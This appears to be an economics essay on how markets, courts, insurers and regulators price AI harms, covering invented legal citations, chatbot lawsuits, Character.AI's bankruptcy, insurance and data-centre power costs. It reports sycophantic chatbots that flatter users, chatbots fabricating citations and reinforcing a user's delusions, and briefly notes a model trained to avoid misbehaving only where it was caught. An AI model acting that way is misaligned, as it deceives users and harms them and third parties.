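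Some of the fall will disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and Robert's article, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. Britain also shows no sign of a fall. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases there, which grew from 76 in early September (Lee 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 eight weeks later (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The numbers are small and may partly reflect closer attention from judges.

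The fines may have been too small and too unlikely to change much. By Vaquill's count, only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment was $3,000. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes a lawyer three hours, worth $200 each. If a $3,000 fine were the only risk, skipping the check would save money on average unless the chance of a fine was above one in five. But one American case ended in payments of $110,204, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Even so, a lawyer can file invented cases and still win because the client was right anyway, as Charlotin told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

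Most of the American entries on the list, 885 of 1,492, involve people representing themselves. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and they usually have no subscription to the databases that would reveal it. Many rely on free or cheap chatbots, so an AI company loses little or no revenue if they stop using its product. A judge can fine them or reject their argument, but neither penalty costs the company anything.

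Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the recent fall. The growing use of AI supports this view. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey of law students working at firms over the summer, in which 96 per cent said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. If more lawyers are using AI and fewer are filing invented cases, each use has probably become safer. Lawyers may also be checking more. The Free Law Project, a non-profit for which Hicks writes, lets anyone look up a citation for free and offers software that can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Judges may also mention the problem less often because they have grown used to it, and the figures can't separate these explanations.

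### Errors that buyers cannot see

An invented case is easy to catch because it isn't in any database. Hicks contrasts it with a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point, or one that a higher court has overturned. She also cites tests by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A client who loses for that reason may never find out. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a US appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Buyers and judges may be pushing suppliers to remove the errors they can see, while the rest remain.

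The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 why hidden quality can ruin a market. His example was used cars, some of which are bad ("lemons"). Sellers know which cars are lemons but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls, and then the price falls too.

The same could happen to legal software. Suppose a carefully tested tool costs $80 a month to supply and is worth $100 to a lawyer, while a careless one costs $20 and is worth $40. Both can sell at a profit if lawyers can tell them apart. But if they can't, and half the tools on sale are careful ones, lawyers will pay no more than the average value of $70. The careful supplier would lose $10 a month on each sale, so it leaves the market or stops testing. Once lawyers find that every tool is careless, they pay at most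 $40.

Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can prevent this, because a seller with a reputation has something to lose. AI buyers also have published test results, but Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that a general score was a poor guide to which of the top models was best at Thai law. They ranked 13 models by a widely used index of overall ability and by performance on the legal questions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Among the eight models with the highest general scores, it was only 0.19, although eight is too few for a firm conclusion.

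Product names were no more reliable. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, a model trained on Thai legal text, scored 0.87 out of 10 with a search tool, compared with 1.45 for the general model it was built from. After the extra training, it no longer used the tool. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, another model sold for legal work, scored 5.43, compared with 4.80 for the model it was built from. A law firm would have needed to run a test like this one to know which "legal" model was worth having.

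With some advice, the buyer never learns whether it was correct. Economists call such products credence goods because buyers have to take their quality on trust even after using them. Thai social security law once prevented siblings from claiming a dead relative's pension payment, but since 2015 it has let them claim it when there are no closer relatives. A chatbot relying on the old text would tell an eligible sister that she has no claim. She would probably drop the matter, satisfied with the clear answer, and the supplier would lose nothing.

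Citations are meant to solve this by letting users check an answer, but they help only if the cited page supports it. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes an audit of 1,826 citations that Perplexity, a search service, gave for claims about technology companies. In the audit, 34.7 per cent of the citations led to pages that would not open or contained none of the figures in question. The AI Downside is an anonymous blog that collects criticisms of AI, so the number needs confirmation. If it is roughly right, many paying users either have not checked the citations or have not minded the bad ones.

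Checking AI output for errors could become easier. Liu and colleagues planted errors in real legal briefs and asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, to find them using legal databases. It caught 84 per cent, but its scores imply that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tests two simpler precautions for academic references: asking several models the same question and asking one model repeatedly. Keeping only the references that recurred reduced the share of invented ones. Newer models should do better at both tasks, and the more of this work software can do, the fewer errors will stay hidden from buyers.

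### When the buyer is not the user

Employers choose software for their staff, and schools choose it for their pupils. If a tool gives poor answers, an employee may spend the afternoon correcting them while the manager who signed the contract sees only that the work arrived on time. The employee can complain but cannot switch tools. A pupil who learns something false may not know to complain. A buyer can discover many of these problems by asking users about their experience or measuring the results.

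A lawyer chooses the AI tool and gains the time it saves, but the client can lose the case. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, points out that some of the affected cases concern criminal charges or a parent's right to keep a child. Opposing lawyers and courts, who never chose the tool either, lose time looking for cited cases that do not exist.

Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Ninety per cent of the firms had 25 or fewer lawyers, and half were one lawyer working alone. Small firms are very common in the United States, and she did not compare their share of the cases with their share of the profession, so these figures don't prove that small firms are more careless. But a lawyer working alone has no colleague to catch a mistake, and most clients cannot judge legal research.

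### When buyers prefer the harmful version

In all these cases the buyer would want a better product if they could see the difference. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is harder for a market to correct because users may notice it and like it. A sycophantic model tends to agree with users and praise them whether or not they are right.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two controlled experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers assigned some people to a version that took their side and others to one that did not, then asked both groups to rate the conversation and their intentions on seven-point scales.

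| Participants' ratings | Effect of the flattering version (points) |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.06 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.51 |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | +0.38 |
| Trust in the chatbot's performance | +0.30 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.51 |

The estimates control for differences in personality, background and attitudes to AI, and all are too large to be plausibly due to chance. They measure what people said they would do, which may differ from what those people later did. Taking a user's side is also not always wrong, since some participants were presumably in the right. But the chatbot that made people less willing to make peace was also the one they wanted to use again, so a supplier that followed its users' ratings would choose it.

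OpenAI had made a choice like this a few months earlier. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which praised users' ideas so extravagantly that many complained or mocked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The following week it explained that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra training signal, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the favourable numbers and released the update.

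The withdrawal shows that users can punish flattery when it becomes absurd, but it is weaker evidence about milder flattery, which can pass for good service. The people in the experiment rated the flattering answers as better, so they had nothing to complain about. Some of the harm also falls on others, such as the friend who never gets an apology. The harm can be much worse than a quarrel, as in the deaths over which families have sued chatbot companies.

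When users prefer a chatbot that flatters them, price feedback encourages the harm. More competition could make the problem worse, since a company that made its chatbot more candid might lose users to one that did not. Buyers who are not the users may do better. An employer has little to gain from a chatbot that tells staff their plans are excellent, and may pay more for one that finds the mistakes.

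## Harms to others that courts and insurers can price

People harmed by an AI product they never bought may be able to sue its supplier, even though they can't put pressure on it by cancelling a subscription. A court award compensates the victim, and the prospect of paying one gives a company a reason to take care beforehand.

### When a precaution pays for itself

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory. In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2000) calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected reduction in harm. A company counts only what it expects to pay, so it gains from a precaution only if:

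cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of harm × chance that a court holds the company liable × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets

Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $20 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $50 million a year. A company that had $10 billion and was certain to be held liable would reduce its own expected losses by the same amount, so it would take the precaution. A company with only $1 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution would reduce its expected losses by only $5 million a year, and it would skip it.

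Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it may owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the risk as a possible loss of $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to pay in full.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. A company that takes the required precaution owes nothing. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the precaution only reduces its expected payments. The table applies both rules to the $20 million precaution, assuming that courts never miss a case and would count this precaution as reasonable care.

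| Company's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | Under neither rule |
| $3 billion | $15 million | $30 million | Only under negligence |
| $5 billion | $25 million | $50 million | Under both |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Under both |

Under a negligence rule, a court has to decide which precautions were reasonable, which is hard when the technology changes every few months. A company that took those precautions also pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it may release a system whose dangers outweigh its benefits.

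Regulators can require precautions directly instead of relying on liability. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between the two. Liability has the advantage when companies understand the risks better than a regulator does, because it lets them choose the precautions. It is also often cheaper to run, since courts deal only with harms that have happened. Regulation has the advantage when companies could not pay for the harm or victims would probably not sue.

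AI developers usually know more about their own models than governments do, which favours liability over regulation. But victims may not know that a model contributed to their harm, and the largest possible harms exceed any company's assets. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), finds that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators lack information and companies don't always have to pay for the harm they cause.

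### What courts have done so far

Courts have had little trouble with simple cases. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was, in effect, a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

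The case settled who was responsible, but few people would go to a tribunal over a sum as small as C$800. If one misled passenger in a hundred did, the airline would pay for about 1 per cent of the harm. It would have a much stronger reason to fix the chatbot if passengers also stopped flying with it.

Lawsuits over deaths involve far more money. They also matter because users who like a flattering chatbot won't push its supplier to change it. Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming intensely attached to one of these characters, and his mother sued that October. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the mother's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's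 words as constitutionally protected speech.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. The company settled several suits in early 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Settlements spare families a trial, but they create no precedent. When the terms are secret, other companies and their insurers also don't learn how much a user's death is likely to cost them.

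The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about a month later, but argued in court that Raine had misused the product. Regulators were also investigating chatbot companies that autumn, so these changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

The most direct test of liability to outsiders is a suit over the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions about her. Adams was not the user, so she had no subscription to cancel and no chance to notice the fault. To win, her estate has to show that the chatbot's answers contributed to a crime another person committed, which is much harder than showing that an airline's website gave the wrong fare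 rules.

### What a bankrupt company can pay

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued the business at $1 billion in 2023, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In its filings, the company blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and regulators' demands.

Character.ai's costs alone would probably have bankrupted it. In 2025 the company spent about $10 million a month on computing, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to figures in Bot Mutiny that the news site 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive. Other AI companies also lose money, but Koebler (2026) argues in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the main difference is that larger rivals can keep raising cash or pay for AI with advertising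 income. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits drive dangerous companies out of business.

Character.ai's bankruptcy is more informative about what happens to people with claims. In early December the company chose a buyer for its platform, which bid just over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. Both deals needed court approval, and the court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

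The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). After such a sale, someone with a claim against the old company generally can't pursue the buyer and has to seek a share of the proceeds. The proceeds first pay lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. People with injury claims usually rank with the ordinary creditors, and shareholders come last.

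The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the platform bid was cash. Disney's payment brings the total to $44.7 million. The company owed more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the claims paid first take $14.7 million, and the company then owes $50 million to ordinary creditors and $50 million to injured families. Each would receive 30 cents per dollar owed.

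Families may recover more if insurance covers their claim or if they can sue someone else. Google was a defendant in several of the cases, and it can pay. In August 2024 it spent a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders. Much of that money went to the startup's shareholders, which shows how a company can create a great deal of wealth and still have little left when claims arrive.

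The creditors' interests also conflict with those of users, whose accounts and chat histories are part of the sale. Harrison Dupré reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale over children's privacy. The company replied that the buyer would run the platform rather than trade in data, and that accounts belonging to users under 18 would not transfer. Protecting this data is reasonable, but it probably leaves less money for the people the company harmed.

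### Driverless cars, where the evidence is better

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has almost none of these problems. It designs the driving software, runs the cars and records what they do. A crash leaves a damaged vehicle and a police report, and Alphabet can afford to pay for the harm.

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo chose the comparison, but the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Deaths are harder to judge because American drivers have about 1.2 fatal injuries per 100 million miles, so only about three would be expected over this distance.

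Even here, regulation rather than liability stopped the most recent problem. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided. With nobody to compensate, it would have paid nothing in court. The ban did cost it freeway business, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

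A regulator's power to withdraw a permit makes near misses expensive, because losing the permit can cost a company much more than any damages award. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck. Regulators said that Cruise had withheld information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business fourteen months later, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

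### Developer or user

Waymo both builds and operates its system, but usually one company develops an AI model and another uses it. Making the user liable encourages it to check the output, while making the developer liable encourages it to build a more accurate model. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study this choice.

In the model, a professional such as a doctor or an architect considers an action that could harm a third party, and an AI system recommends whether to go ahead. The system is reliable with probability *p*. A reliable system is always right, and an unreliable one is right half the time by luck. The professional can pay to check the system, which exposes an unreliable answer with probability *m*. The developer can spend money to raise *p*, but nobody outside the company can see how much it spends.

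If *p*, the share of recommendations that are reliable, is 90 per cent, ten in every hundred are unreliable and five of those are wrong. A check that catches 60 per cent of unreliable recommendations prevents three of the five errors. If *p* rises to 99 per cent, the same check prevents only 0.3 errors per hundred recommendations, so it is much less likely to be worth its cost.

For this reason, De Chiara and colleagues find that the best liability rule may change as the technology improves. It can be better to hold the user liable while checking is essential, but liability should fall on the developer once the system is accurate enough to use without checks, because nothing else in their model gives the developer a reason to make hidden improvements.

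Making the developer liable can discourage people from using AI at all. A doctor who can pass on the legal bill has little reason to check the AI's work. But a wrong diagnosis would still damage the doctor's reputation, so the doctor may prefer not to use the AI. Better human checkers can also lead the developer to invest too little in accuracy. The model has only one developer and one user, both indifferent to risk, so it can't show which rule is best for a particular industry. But its results are a reason to revisit rules that lawmakers wrote for the weaker systems of a few years ago.

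### Insurance as a price on risk

Insurance can replace the uncertain cost of a lawsuit with a regular premium. If an insurer charges careless companies more than careful ones, the careless companies have a reason to improve before anyone is hurt. To set these premiums, the insurer has to estimate how often losses will happen, how large they will be and whether many could happen at once.

Insurers can price driverless cars relatively easily because they have a century of car insurance claims to draw on. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers, and found that the driverless cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Insurers have no comparable record for a software agent that reads a company's email and makes purchases. The model behind the agent may also change several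 times during a one-year policy, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to future ones.

Losses that happen together are harder to insure. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims costing $100 million in total, and it will rarely pay more than $130 million. A premium slightly above $10,000 per company is enough. But if all 10,000 use the same AI model and one fault would hit them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the remaining year.

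The average loss is the same, but the insurer has to keep nearly $10 billion available. If holding that money costs it 5 per cent a year, the premium rises to about $60,000 per company. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused by a single provider's mistake.

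Some insurers have responded by seeking to exclude AI from their coverage. The Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the insured company to pay for its own AI accidents. That may give a rich company a strong reason to take care, but victims may receive nothing if the company is poor.

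Other firms sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover legal claims when an AI tool performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. An insurer that tests a system before covering it can charge more if it finds faults, as fire insurers do for buildings without sprinklers.

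Insurance premiums encourage care only if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is. In Shavell's 1986 model, companies buy full cover and take the right amount of care when insurers can see their precautions and the companies have enough assets at risk. When insurers can't see precautions, an insured company takes less care because the insurer will pay for the harm. An insurer can easily verify that a chatbot checks users' ages, but it is much harder to verify that a developer investigated every worrying test result before release.

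Companies that can't pay for the harm they might cause also have less reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, the person with $30,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium for full cover on insuring the $70,000 they could never have paid. Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory, as most do for motorists. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful when insurers can't observe how much care they take, and that financial requirements can keep out small companies whose work would have been worth the risk.

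### How lawmakers are changing liability

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue over defective software. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Liability is strict, so victims don't have to prove that the producer was careless. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused their injury, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

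The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses such as Moffatt's, or discrimination and breaches of privacy on their own. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have reached further. De Chiara and colleagues describe it as introducing a presumption of fault for AI operators across a broad range of damages. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so victims of harms the first directive excludes depend on national laws, which vary by country.

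In the United States, judges mostly decide AI cases under older rules about negligence and defective products. A 1996 law protects websites from liability for other people's posts, but it is still uncertain how far it applies to text that a chatbot writes. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Another California law, SB 243, requires safeguards on companion chatbots and lets people harmed by violations sue for at least $1,000 for each one. That minimum matters when the harm is real but hard to measure, because a lawsuit might otherwise cost more than the person suing could win.

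### Harm too large for anyone to pay

None of these changes solves the problem of the company with $1 billion that might cause $10 billion of harm. After the worst harms, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, there might be no working court to award damages, and the threat of a lawsuit would then have little effect.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The award would reflect the catastrophic risk the company took, so the company would pay for that risk before a catastrophe happened. Weil would also apply strict liability to dangerous AI development and require developers to carry insurance.

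In the earlier example, the company has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm but can pay only $1 billion, so other people bear an expected loss of $90 million a year. Suppose the same fault also has a 10 per cent yearly chance of causing a minor accident that costs $5 million. If the court adds $900 million in punitive damages to each minor accident, the company expects to pay $90 million a year for the risk it had been ignoring.

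Suppose the $20 million precaution halves both risks. It now saves the company about $50 million a year, the same as its value to society, instead of $5 million, so the company takes it. The court can collect the $905 million award because the company's assets exceed that amount.

The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. In this example, if the minor accident were as rare as the catastrophe, the award would have to be $9 billion, which the company could not pay either. The accident has to be about nine times as likely as the catastrophe for the company to be able to pay the award. The method would not cover a danger that gave no warning.

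A company might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For instance, it could train a model not to misbehave in the situations where people had caught it. Weil proposes concentrating punitive damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. That is sensible, but a court would have to decide which accidents those are, and AI researchers disagree about that.

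Another objection is that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. Two juries that put it at 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent would make awards that differed a hundredfold. Supporters can reply that a regulator setting safety rules has to make a similar guess, and that ignoring the risk amounts to guessing zero. A court also has the advantage of a real accident to examine. Even so, awards that varied this much would be hard for companies to plan around and for insurers to price.

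American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil would award them without either. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the actual damages would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 180 times the actual damages. But in a 1993 case the Court considered the harm the defendant's conduct could have caused, which gives Weil's argument some support.

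Large penalties for near misses would also give companies a reason to hide them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. A company expecting a $900 million award against it might risk that fine and hide the incident, so Weil's proposal would need much heavier penalties for concealment.

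Critics point out that AI brings benefits its developers can't charge for, such as medical discoveries that other companies build on. If developers paid for all the harm but received only part of the benefit, they might develop too little. A government could subsidise research with wide benefits. This would be better than excusing developers from paying for harm, which rewards dangerous projects as much as useful ones.

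If insurance were compulsory, someone other than the developer would have to judge a system's risk, and the developer could not release a system that no insurer would cover. But an insurer with $20 billion has little reason to distinguish between a $20 billion disaster and a $2 trillion one, since either would bankrupt it.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, American plant operators must buy private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator contributes, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses. Because each company helps pay for the others' accidents, each has a reason to care about safety across the industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up a shared body to inspect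 one another's plants.

Critics regard the limit as a subsidy, because plants don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. But without the limit, operators might still be unable to pay for them. Japan puts unlimited liability on nuclear operators, yet compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster exceeded ¥10 trillion. This was far more than the operator could pay, and the government had to provide finance. AI has fewer leading developers to share a loss than the United States has reactors, and the possible damage has no obvious upper limit. Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), nevertheless recommends a version of the nuclear system for AI, with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance. This system would cover a severe accident that society survived, but not the worst outcomes.

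Some groups want a court to act before any such harm occurs. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. An order to stop would not depend on how much the companies could pay. A judge would have to decide that the danger outweighed the new models' benefits before either had appeared.

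## Electricity, water and jobs: prices that cover part of the cost

A family whose electricity bill rises because data centres have opened in the region usually can't sue anyone, because the data centres bought power at the market price like every other customer. Their effect on the family's bill is a pecuniary externality, an effect that works through prices, so the money the family loses goes to someone else.

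Suppose a region's existing customers use 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 100 million megawatt-hours. (An average American home uses a little under one megawatt-hour a month.) New data centres add 10 terawatt-hours of demand, and the price rises from $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour because the extra power costs more to produce. Existing customers now pay generators $1 billion more a year for the same electricity. If the extra power costs generators $55 per megawatt-hour on average, they also make $50 million on the new sales. Data centre operators gain too, or they wouldn't buy the power. The total gains are larger than the losses, but customers who own no shares in power plants are still worse off.

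The higher price also gives companies a reason to build power plants. If new plants can produce power for $52, the price eventually falls to about $52, and existing customers pay only $200 million more than they did at first. Pollution has no such remedy, because the neighbours' losses from a plant's smoke don't become anyone's income, and thicker smoke doesn't give a company a reason to clean it up.

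### What happened to power prices

This argument depends on supply responding, which has barely happened in the largest American power market, PJM Interconnection. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It holds auctions in which power plant owners promise that their plants will be available in a future year, and it pays them for this capacity on top of what they earn from selling electricity.

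PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator. For a household that adds two kilowatts to peak demand, that is an increase from about $21 a year to $197. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 per cent in 2025, partly because of this increase.

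The next three auctions all ended at a price cap that PJM had agreed on with state governors. The table combines results from PJM, its market monitor and POWER Magazine.

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost | Increase due to data centres (monitor's estimate) | New or upgraded capacity | Shortfall against reliability target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 2,668 MW | 209 MW |
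| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 774 MW | 6,517 MW |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 525 MW | 6,831 MW |

Prices stayed at about eleven times their 2024 level, yet each auction attracted less new capacity than the one before. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, a worldwide shortage of equipment for gas plants, and auctions that guarantee a price for only one year when a plant takes decades to pay for itself. Investors also doubt that all the forecast data centres will be built. The cap may discourage building too, but without it the 2027 auction would have cost $26.3 billion, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

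Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions to data centres (Utility Dive, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). The monitor gets such figures by comparing an auction's actual cost with an estimate of its cost without data centres. The difference includes the higher price that data centres pay. It also overstates what other customers lose, because some buyers own power plants or have long-term contracts. PJM (2026) gives the same warning about the total.

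Most of the $29.4 billion is therefore a transfer to the owners of existing plants, and Monitoring Analytics calls it a "massive wealth transfer". Blaming the newest customer is somewhat arbitrary, because every user keeps the price high when power is scarce, including a household that runs its air conditioning on the hottest afternoon. But data centres account for nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts that PJM added to its forecast of peak demand for the 2027 auction, according to PJM (2025).

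Data centres did not cause most of the recent rise in wholesale power costs, though. By the monitor's figures, the full cost of a megawatt-hour in PJM, including capacity and transmission, rose from $55.52 in 2024 to $82.67 in 2025. Capacity accounted for $9.48 of that $27.15 increase, and more expensive fuel and other power-plant supplies for about $9.94. In 2026, up to the monitor's August report, data-centre load made up 9 per cent of the $56.7 billion in wholesale costs (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*).

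Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) mainly blame PJM in *Full of Cold Air*. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that its errors will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data and shares its full method only with subscribers. Both explanations could be true, since a badly designed auction would make any surge in demand more expensive.

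### Paying for data centres that may never open

PJM buys capacity to meet a forecast, so customers can pay for demand that never appears. Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centres in the 2027 auction was for ones that did not yet exist. If those data centres are never built, the companies that inflated the forecast will owe other customers nothing. This is worse than an ordinary price rise because the forecast can also lead investors to build the wrong plants.

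PJM planned a special purchase of 6,800 megawatts to cover its shortfall, but analysts thought it might need as little as 630 after utilities sharply lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They said going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

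On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring says the companies cannot keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to arrange their own new power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Monitoring Analytics would also let a data centre connect without new supply if it agreed to be cut off first in a shortage. Each company would then have a financial reason to forecast its needs accurately.

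### Who pays for the grid

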